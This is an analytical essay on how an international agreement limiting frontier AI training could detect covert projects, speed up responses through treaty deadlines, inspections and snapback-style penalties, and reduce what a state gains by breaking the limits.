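An agreement that forbids the steps before training lets other governments detect a violation and make a modest demand while they can still stop the project. A threat can still deter a government that has not yet hidden any chips. A government that has hidden a few can declare them and blame a clerical error, which is much easier than surrendering a finished model. On the same principle, Koopmanschap and Barten say monitors should control any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement, whatever its owner is doing with it.

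### From the first hidden chip to the forbidden run

The MIRI draft has a rule for each step toward a forbidden model. The earlier the step, the more easily a state can give an innocent explanation for it.

| Step | Rule in the MIRI draft | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips | Parties register every set above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days | A company lost track of old servers |
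| Undeclared data centre | Parties keep all such sets in declared, monitored facilities | The site does secret military work unrelated to AI |
| Refused inspection | The host grants access within 24 hours | The site holds other secrets |
| Small excess run | Inspectors approve any run above 10^22 FLOP; further training of older models stops at 10^23 | Engineers underestimated the size of the run |
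| Forbidden run | Nobody trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Hardly any |

The chip rule provides most of the protection. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach even 10^22 FLOP, so a state that kept to the rule could hardly break the training limit. The rule also covers chips in separate buildings if fast connections link them, which makes it harder to split a large cluster into small legal ones. Parties would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. They would also count broken chips as working until officials had certified their destruction, because otherwise A could report ten thousand chips as scrap and send them to a covert site.

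Gathering chips in declared facilities makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the MIRI draft includes such consolidation, though six include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. An agreement could also require dismantling the existing chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they prefer to keep the chips so that people can continue using today's AI.

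Limits on training give B much less time, because a large covert project could exceed all of them within hours. The 10^22 FLOP limit is more useful at declared sites, where American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve a run in writing before it began and check that its code used only permitted methods. A developer who skipped this step for a run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP would probably have built nothing dangerous, but B could object while the breach was small, before A had grown used to larger ones.

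The draft also treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so B does not have to prove what A intended. This would save time in a real emergency, but the law would treat an engineer's miscalculation the same way as a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence.

### What the parties may do on suspicion

Under the MIRI draft, a government that suspects a violation first asks for an explanation. The other side must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the concerned government can request a challenge inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Until then, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Each country must accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

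The weak point is the decision to inspect, which belongs to an Executive Council that acts only by consensus and at first has only two members, the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory or block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative version from If Anyone Builds It, has a council of 15 that approves inspections by majority vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections even harder to block. They go ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against them within 12 hours, and neither the state that requested the inspection nor the state under suspicion may vote. In a council of two, neither member could vote under that rule, so inspections would be automatic up to the yearly limit.

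Scher and colleagues justify the veto by arguing that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that neither is likely to accept one that others could use against it. They also expect each country to keep using its own intelligence services, which need nobody's permission.

The rules on force are much looser. Under the draft, any party may take "protective actions" if it has "credible evidence" that another state is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then carry out cyberattacks, seize chips or launch military strikes. It has to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, but the agreement's own Council reviews the action only afterwards. If A and B are the two Council members, B can therefore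 strike A's data centre without A's consent, even though it needs that consent to send inspectors there.

A refused inspection also has no fixed consequence. The list of violations that can justify protective actions covers chips, training and research but leaves out the article on inspections, so B would have to argue that the refusal was evidence of some other violation. Making refusal a violation with its own prompt and limited penalty would be better, because B can see a refusal months before it could prove what was inside the building.

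### Tripwires

Announcing a penalty may not be enough, since A can still doubt that B will impose it. This is partly why Altman favours tripwires, and he cites West Berlin as a precedent. About 12,000 American, British and French troops were stationed there, deep inside East Germany, during the Cold War. They could not have held the city against a Soviet attack, but Schelling wrote bluntly that they could die, and their governments could then hardly have failed to respond.

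A tripwire force protects only against moves that cross its line, and the Soviet Union found ways around the garrison without ever attacking it. In 1948 it blocked the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin, leaving the Western powers to decide whether to shoot their way through. They flew in supplies instead. In August 1961 East Germany built the Berlin Wall on its own side of the line, and Western troops did not interfere.

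Challengers increasingly prefer to seize places without a garrison. This could mean that troops act as a tripwire, or only that states put troops in the places they value most and would fight for anyway. Colas notes in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (2022) that Altman's research also shows that a vigorous military response during a seizure is often enough to make it fail. That fits the case for acting early, although a seizure in progress is far easier to see than a hidden training run.

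Like the Berlin garrison, an AI tripwire would need to make a violation unmistakable and make it very hard for the victim's government to do nothing. Inspectors living at a data centre could do the first, because A would have to deceive or expel them to misuse the site. An expulsion is public and has a clear date, as when North Korea expelled inspectors in December 2002. A covert site has no inspectors, so the tripwire there would have to be a rule, such as the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Such a rule would make a violation clear only after B had found the chips.

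The second part is harder. Expelling inspectors doesn't kill them, so B's government remains free to protest and do nothing more. It could commit itself to respond in other ways, for instance with a law that halted chip exports to any country that refused an inspection. Timing matters too. Altman argues that Japan's chance to put troops on the Senkaku Islands, which China claims, is gradually closing as China grows stronger, and that placing a tripwire can itself be a provocation. Inspectors would probably provoke least if they moved in when the agreement began, before either side had accused the other of anything.

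### Faster decisions and the Iranian snapback

Better monitoring doesn't help if governments then spend a year arguing. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of nuclear arms control that separated three tasks: collecting information, judging how much a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. Sensors and spies speed up only the collection of information.

North Korea is an example of how long it can take to check a suspicion. In August 1998, newspapers reported that American intelligence suspected a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of talks, an American team got in the following May, nine months after the reports, and found within a few days that the tunnels were empty.

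An agreement can save time by setting the penalty beforehand and making it automatic. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted UN sanctions but included a "snapback" that could restore them. Normally the Security Council needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member to impose sanctions, so Russia or China could have blocked new ones. Under the snapback, once a party to the deal complained of serious non-compliance, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and Britain, France or the United States could veto that.

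The procedure worked on schedule in 2025:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 August | Britain, France and Germany notify the Security Council, starting the 30 days |
| 19 September | A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted fails, with four votes for, nine against and two abstentions |
| 26 September | The Council rejects a Russian and Chinese attempt to delay the sanctions |
| 27 September | The sanctions return |

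The rules allowed little delay. If no member proposed a resolution within ten days of the complaint, the Council's president had to do so, according to the text published by the Jewish Virtual Library. Nobody had to negotiate the restored measures, because they came from six earlier resolutions. They included an arms embargo, asset freezes, travel bans and limits on missile development, as Massoud reported in *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* (2025).

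But someone still had to trigger the snapback, and the Europeans waited six years after Iran began to exceed the deal's enrichment limits in July 2019, the year after the United States left it. Even then, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, they offered to extend the deadline if Iran would resume talks with the United States, meet its inspection obligations and address its highly enriched uranium. They may have acted then mainly because their right to use the mechanism was about to expire that October.

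The snapback also could not make Iran cooperate. Iran moved to suspend a recent inspection agreement with the IAEA and challenged the sanctions' legality. IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* reports Iran's argument that the three European countries had in effect already left the nuclear deal and skipped the required dispute procedure. Russia and China refused to treat the sanctions as valid, and no UN vote could make them enforce an embargo.

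An AI agreement could use the same reversal for inspections, which would go ahead unless the parties agreed to cancel them. It could also set a deadline by which a complaint must lead to a penalty or a formal decision to drop it, so that a government could not put off the choice for six years. The MIRI draft allows one fast decision of this kind, in which the head of its technical body can immediately tighten the limits on training, chips and research for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. Either Council member can veto the change.

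### Adding up the response time

To respond in time, B has to notice the first sign of a violation (detection), establish what happened and who was responsible (attribution), choose a response (decision), and wait for it to work (effect). The table gives an illustrative number of days for each.

| Stage | Nothing agreed beforehand | Deadlines agreed | Deadlines agreed and earlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|
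| Detection | 150 | 150 | 60 |
| Attribution | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Decision | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Effect | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | **360** | **260** | **170** |

With agreed deadlines, attribution takes 20 days: five for A's explanation, one to get into the site, and 14 to inspect it and analyse the results. The 30 days for a decision match the snapback. The 60 days for the response to take effect match the longer of two delays that Gan considers for restarting AI development.

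In Gan's main example, the follower's response window is 12 months at the start of the pause and falls to six after about 23 months. Counting a month as 30 days, the window shrinks from 360 days to 180. The slowest response takes 360 days, which uses up the whole of the longer window. Agreed deadlines cut this to 260 days, which is still too long for the shorter window. Only deadlines combined with earlier detection fit within it, at 170 days. Even that combination would fail if B had to build a data centre before it could respond. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Construction at that speed would raise the total to 230 days.

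B can improve its chances of detecting a violation early, but it can't choose the day. At the lowest monitoring rate that deters cheating at the start of Gan's example, B has a 32 percent chance of detecting a violation within 12 months. But if the later stages take 210 days, only a detection in the first five months leaves enough time for them, and the chance of that is 15 percent. Agreed deadlines raise it to 23 percent. In a six-month window, the chance of detecting a violation early enough is zero without agreed deadlines and 7 percent with them. To get back to 32 percent by monitoring alone, B would need to find violations at about five times the original rate.

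Forbidding an earlier step can help more than either. Suppose A must spend eight months secretly gathering chips before the six-month window opens. If hiding chips is a violation, and monitors are as likely to notice it as they are to notice later work, B has 14 months to detect and respond. With agreed deadlines, B's chance of doing both in time rises from 7 to 28 percent.

Because the window shrinks, Gan concludes that a long pause needs a response standard that tightens over time, an earlier end date or other safeguards. For a faster response at declared sites, Scher and colleagues mention switches inside each data centre that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. The switches would take effect almost immediately, but they would not affect a covert site, and neither country could undo a mistaken shutdown.

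### False alarms

Acting on early steps means acting on weaker evidence. Suppose a country has 2,000 buildings that could hold a small data centre, and one of them secretly does. A screening method has an 80 percent chance of flagging the covert site and a 2 percent chance of flagging each of the others. It would flag about 40 other buildings, so each flagged building would have about a 2 percent chance of being the covert site. With 20 inspections a year, B could visit about half of the flagged buildings and would have roughly a 40 percent chance of finding the site in the first year.

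Those odds are good enough to justify an inspection but far too low to justify a strike, so it makes sense to match the response to the step. A suspicious building would lead automatically to a visit, a refused visit to a suspension of chip shipments, and a confirmed hidden cluster to demands for its removal. B could reverse the first two responses if it turned out to be wrong, but it could not easily reverse an attack or a decision to restart its own AI development. MIRI warns that governments that doubt they can stop a dash for superintelligence may abandon the agreement and join the race, and a false alarm could set off the same reaction.

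Inspections carry their own risk, since 20 visits a year at a day's notice would give a rival many chances to look inside military sites. To limit this risk, the draft lets the host approve the inspectors and restricts what they may pass on. Host approval could also cause delay if A kept rejecting names, which is presumably why the parties would keep lists of inspectors approved in advance.

### Cheating before the agreement begins

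Strict rules on early steps also give a state a reason to take those steps before the rules apply. If A gathers its chips before the agreement enters into force, B loses the extra eight months in the example above. Because the draft forbids possession, hidden chips become illegal once the 120-day declaration period ends, no matter when A bought them. But by then A may have finished the part of the project that was easiest to detect.

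Scher and colleagues consider phasing in the rule, with ten days to declare and centralise sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. This would let inspectors start with the largest sites, but Scher and colleagues concede that it might give states more opportunities to hide chips. Negotiators could instead demand sales records from several years before the agreement and limit the time between signature and entry into force.

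Existing models create a similar problem. Because the draft would leave them in use, developers could rush to finish large training runs before the start date, much as the nuclear powers rushed to test in 1958. Negotiators could remove that incentive by choosing an earlier cut-off date, but they would have to announce the date at the start of the talks, before anyone knew whether there would be an agreement.

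The incentive returns if the agreement has a fixed end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that developers who expect no renewal could use the final months to prepare for a larger effort. An agreement without an end date avoids this but needs a withdrawal rule with a notice period long enough for the other parties to react. Four months, about the time it took to build the fastest-built frontier facility, would be shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements in a study the paper cites. The 12 months in the MIRI draft would give them more time, if the departing state waited that long.

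## How can an agreement reduce what a state gains by finishing?

Some covert projects may finish however good the monitoring is, so an agreement also needs terms that make a finished model less valuable to the state that built it. The other parties can impose lasting penalties, stop that state from running the model on a large scale, catch up quickly, or refuse to give it more favourable limits later because it has the model. None of these measures depends on the state deleting the weights, which nobody could verify. They can also give a government that has already started cheating less reason to rush to finish.

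### How far the value has to fall

In Gan's main example, a successful breakout is worth 3.2 to A, compliance 2.5 and a race 1.0, so B needs a 32 percent chance of catching A in time. Gan leaves out punishment after a breakout. The figures below extend the example and don't come from Gan's paper. If A expects to lose *P* once it finishes, the chance of detection that B needs is

*q* = (3.2 − *P* − 2.5)/(3.2 − *P* − 1.0) = (0.7 − *P*)/(2.2 − *P*).

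An expected penalty of 0.35 lowers this from 32 to 19 percent. At an expected penalty of 0.7, a breakout is worth no more than complying, even if B has no chance of catching it.

The penalty would also let the agreement last longer. A penalty of 0.35 reduces the monitoring needed to deter A by about 45 percent, so cooperation can hold until month 31.8 of the pause instead of month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would give the same gain.

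The penalty's effect depends on whether A also incurs it when B stops the project in time. If A loses 0.35 either way, B needs only a 16 percent chance of detection to deter A. But once A had started, it would face the same penalty whether or not it finished, so the penalty would give it no reason to slow down. An agreement could discourage both starting and finishing by punishing every covert project and punishing finished ones more.

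Limits on use and a right to catch up work differently, because they reduce the control that a breakout brings. Gan assumes that success brings all of it. If A ends up with a share *s* instead, a finished breakout is worth

0.8 × (1 + 4*s*) − 0.8 = 3.2*s*.

Finishing gives A less than the 2.5 it gets by complying whenever *s*, its resulting share of control, is below about 78 percent. So if the other parties can keep a little over a fifth of control, even without undoing the breakout, A does better to comply even when it is certain it won't be caught.

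That holds only while B complies too. If A expects B to cheat, waiting is worth 0.6 and racing is worth 1.0, so A will race. The thresholds also depend on how much A values control. If full control were worth 8 instead of 4, the penalty would have to be 2.1 to remove the temptation, and A's share of control would have to stay below 67 percent.

### Penalties that last

A will discount any penalty that it doubts B will impose. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will impose a penalty worth 0.7, it expects to lose only 0.35.

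A has good reason to doubt that B would punish it once the model exists, because punishment could no longer prevent the model from being built. B would have to give up trade and risk retaliation, and A might offer concessions to avoid punishment. B might also fear that harsh treatment would push A to abandon the limits it still observed. The main reason to punish A would be to deter the next violation, but even parties that kept trading with A would benefit from that deterrence.

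The United States quickly eased its sanctions on India and Pakistan for reasons like these. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Neither had joined the NPT, so the tests didn't violate it, but an American law required sanctions, and President Clinton imposed them within days. By mid-July Congress had exempted farm exports, because American wheat growers were about to lose sales to Pakistan. In October it allowed the president to waive most of the other measures. President Bush lifted the remaining test-related sanctions in September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and both countries kept their weapons.

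The law made these sanctions easy to impose but did little to stop Congress from removing them. An AI agreement could keep its penalties in force until the other parties voted to end them, with no vote for the violator. The European Union's sanctions over Crimea have a weaker design, since they lapse unless every member government agrees each year to renew them. Members still renewed them for more than a decade, although Russia showed no sign of leaving, which shows that governments can keep up a penalty that has no prospect of reversing the violation.

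A threat is also more believable if carrying it out does the punishers little harm, or even benefits them. According to Scher and colleagues, the MIRI draft lets the Executive Council order a violator to give up AI hardware, impose extra monitoring and restrictions, or call for sanctions. If the other parties received A's chips, or its share of new ones, they would gain by enforcing the rule. But A could veto such an order if it sat on the Council, so the agreement would have to specify the transfer in advance.

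B will often lack proof and is unlikely to impose a severe penalty on suspicion alone. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps for ambiguous cases, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to more intrusive checks, temporary pauses of computing clusters and partial penalties. Smaller steps are easier to take and to reverse, though A might accept a small penalty and continue.

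Penalties may have the least effect on the most powerful states. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* expects that under an agreement in which the parties can't switch off one another's hardware, great powers would face only minor material pressure to comply and would do so mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is worth most if states with advanced AI still gain from trade with states that lack it, which the paper considers uncertain. A government that expected its model to make it self-sufficient would care less about sanctions, and one that gained a decisive advantage might not face any.

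### Limits on running the model

Even if B cannot find the weights, it may be able to stop A from running the model on a large scale. The simplest measure is a cap on the total computing capacity of each country's data centres. Aarne and Petrie think governments could check such a cap without new hardware by tracking the chip supply chain. Cloud companies could also refuse to serve a violator. Baker and colleagues expect a cloud company or its government to notice a violation sooner than an international inspector would, so an agreement could require cloud companies and governments to report violations.

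The security processors that Aarne and Petrie study could also require an operating licence, a coded authorisation without which the chip stops working. Suppose A reports that 10,000 chips have gone missing in transit. B can't tell whether this is true, but if it helps to issue the chips' licences and these need regular renewal, it can refuse to renew them. A secret data centre full of "missing" chips would then shut down. Another option is for the processors to disable any chip that is too far from an approved server.

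Alternatively, the chips could enforce a common set of rules, such as a ban on training above a certain size. Every major party would have to sign each new version of the rules, so that none would be subject to changes it hadn't agreed to. Each version might expire after three months. But a state that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign the next version, and everyone else's chips would shut down when the current one expired. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules. Even then, if there were only three signatories, two could extract concessions from the third by threatening to withhold the extension.

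Tampering is the main technical problem. An attacker might need to compromise only one chip to get a model out of the protected system, but would need to compromise many to run it on a large scale. The hardware is therefore better at limiting use than at keeping the weights secret. Inspectors could thoroughly test random chips from the factory. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. They would be less likely to find a flaw in the shared design, which might let A unlock a very large number of chips at once.

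Chips made before the agreement would lack these controls, and A could still use a few unmonitored chips for hacking. Limits on use would be much more effective against a plan to run millions of AI researchers or transform A's economy.

### The right to resume

If B can quickly resume its own development, A's lead may not last long enough to be worth much. Under an agreement that relied only on verification, B could resume at once. Chips that enforce the rules would delay B, because it would first have to learn to unlock its own chips, something A may have already spent years learning to do.

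In Aarne and Petrie's model, complying with an agreement is worth 1 to state A. If winning a race against state B is worth 1.5 and the race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating is worth 1.35 times A's chance of winning. If locked chips delay B enough to give A an 80 percent chance, cheating is worth 1.08, slightly more than complying. If B can restart at once and A's chance is only 55 percent, cheating is worth 0.74. These two chances of winning are illustrative, but they show how making an agreement easier to break could reduce a state's incentive to break it.

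The argument fails if A needs only a very short lead. Aarne and Petrie think enforced rules would be more stable if even a short burst of forbidden work could do catastrophic damage or win the race before anyone responded. With nearly continuous verification, A might have to finish within hours, which they thought implausible in 2025.

To be able to resume, B would also have to keep its data centres working and its researchers employed, perhaps on safety research or permitted models. The right to resume reduces what A gains by finishing, but it does so by risking a race that could be very dangerous for everyone.

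B could catch up more safely if A had to share its model. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that will not run a new model until its developer has given specified countries access to it, although this would probably require a trusted intermediary. Those countries could use the model privately but could not copy its weights or remove its safeguards. An agreement could require similar access to a model built by a covert project. B could check that it had received a working model, which is easier than checking that A had deleted every copy. But A might hand over a weaker version, and sharing would be a poor remedy if the model was dangerous to run at all.

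### Open research in Plan A

Plan A would make catching up easier by requiring "total research transparency". According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, the public could see roughly everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customers' data would stay protected. State B would already know what state A's legal laboratories had discovered, so state A's lead would come only from its secret work.

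This would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up most of their intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Planned Obsolescence predicts that governments will probably have to settle for a more limited system of outside audits.

Open research would also help a covert project, which could read everything its rivals published. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the published work would include methods that were later banned, because researchers publish before governments decide what to ban. A state that broke the agreement could adopt them all almost immediately.

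Forethought suggests favouring methods that work only with very large amounts of compute, and designing legal software and chips for each other so that the software would run badly on a covert project's hardware. Both would help against a small hidden project but would do little against a state that broke the agreement in its declared data centres, where it would have plenty of the right chips.

### The threat to destroy compute

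A breach in declared data centres would become more dangerous as Plan A went on, because the plan restrains algorithms while compute keeps growing. Forethought calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. B could hardly resume development and catch up in that time.

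Plan A therefore relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describes two versions in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In one, American chips stop working unless they receive regular codes from China, and Chinese chips need codes from the United States. In the other, each country builds its new data centres where the other could seize them, the United States in a country such as Mongolia and China in a country such as Canada. Kokotajlo recommends doing both. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose the new chips and have to race with far less compute.

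B might not carry out the threat. Forethought notes that if China destroyed America's data centres, the United States would destroy China's. China would lose an enormous amount of economic output and might also weaken its position in the race that followed. In the scenario's projection for 2040, China has 20 percent of the world's active compute and the United States has 35 percent. The threat doesn't cover older chips in storage, of which the United States holds 80 percent and China holds 8 percent. If both countries' active chips were destroyed, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. The Americans might also have already copied the model elsewhere.

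To prevent rapid rebuilding, each side would have to destroy the other's data centres, its chip factories and the robots that could build new ones. By the later years of the plan, these could make up most of the physical economy. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and it expects far stronger opposition to destruction on this scale.

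Kokotajlo replies that the high cost is deliberate, because governments shouldn't destroy each other's data centres over a tariff and would do so only to prevent something worse. Kokotajlo also accepts that they might hold back, for example if a new American president decides that superintelligence is now safe to build and other governments have doubts but aren't frightened enough to wreck the world economy.

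Destruction is therefore a believable response mainly to a breach that looks catastrophic. Sanctions are more believable against a modest violation, because it leaves the other parties strong enough to enforce them. If an agreement relied only on destruction, state A would have little reason to avoid small breaches.

Governments might also misuse the threat or misread the evidence. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that a country less dependent on AI chips could gain an advantage by triggering the destruction on purpose. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would need experts to tell them whether an intelligence explosion had begun, and the experts would probably disagree. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could eventually carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable but could turn a false alarm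 into an economic disaster.

Forethought tentatively prefers to start by freezing the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. A violator would then have less compute to exploit, and everyone would need time to build more chips if the deal failed. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative but warns that nobody can take back a new algorithm. The AI Futures Project would also rather have spare compute for safety methods that make models less efficient. Freezing chips would slow an open breach, but secret projects would benefit more from leaked algorithms.

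### Refusing a new baseline

Suppose state A finishes a model above Plan A's capability limit and the other parties can't get rid of the model. The easiest way to make everyone compliant again is to raise the limit to the model's level. If the parties did that, other states would learn that a government can change the rules by finishing first.

The NPT shows how a rule can favour states that finish early. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, and every other state had to join without nuclear weapons or stay out. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, too late for any other state to qualify by rushing a test. China had first tested a bomb in October 1964, little more than two years before the cutoff. That same month Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear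 programme, said India could test a bomb within 18 months of deciding to. If India had decided then, a test on that schedule would also have met the cutoff. India called the treaty discriminatory and never joined.

India tested its first nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their export controls. For most of the next three decades, India had great difficulty buying reactors and uranium abroad. In 2005 the United States, which wanted India as a partner as China grew stronger, offered to resume civilian nuclear trade. The suppliers' group, which makes decisions by consensus, granted India an exemption in September 2008. India agreed to place 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and kept its weapons and the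 other eight reactors outside the inspections.

India never became a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, but an exemption restored much of the trade it had lost. This came 34 years after its first test, and other governments' refusal to accept the new situation hurt India in the meantime. The exemption also depended on how useful India was to those governments. Pakistan, which tested in the same month as India in 1998, got no similar deal. North Korea has gained less acceptance than India. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate, but North Korea still has its bombs.

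An AI agreement could apply the same limits to every state, whatever models it already had, so that no state gained permanent privileges by finishing before a cutoff. The parties could also agree at the start that a violation would never earn a state a higher limit, a larger share of new chips or more votes. For instance, if they divided new chips in proportion to existing stocks, they would not count any chips that a state had hidden.

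It is difficult to keep the original limit in force while giving other states a right to catch up. If state A finishes a prohibited model and state B is allowed to match it, the limit has risen in practice, and a rule that treats the old one as binding looks artificial. The parties could let everyone else reach A's level but take away part of A's chip supply, so that A would be worse off for having caused the limit to rise.

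### Who pays and who has to act

| Measure | Who must act | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting penalties | Governments that trade with A, for years after the violation | Lost trade and possible retaliation |
| Limits on use | Chip makers, cloud companies and inspectors, mostly beforehand | Security hardware, less privacy, and foreign influence over domestic computing |
| Right to resume | B's government and developers, immediately after discovery | Spare capacity and a more dangerous race |
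| Refusal of a new baseline | Every party whose consent A needs to change the rules | Little money, but continued friction with A |

Refusing to accept a new baseline takes the least effort, because the parties mostly have to withhold their consent. They can also quietly abandon that refusal, especially when a powerful government wants the violator as a partner. The right to resume depends least on other countries, since B can act alone. Penalties need the widest support if A is a large economy, because every major country that keeps trading with A weakens them.

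Limits on use need the most preparation. Engineers would have to design secure chips that rival governments trust, and manufacturers would have to replace much of the existing stock. An agreement reached soon would therefore have to rely mainly on penalties and on B's ability to restart.
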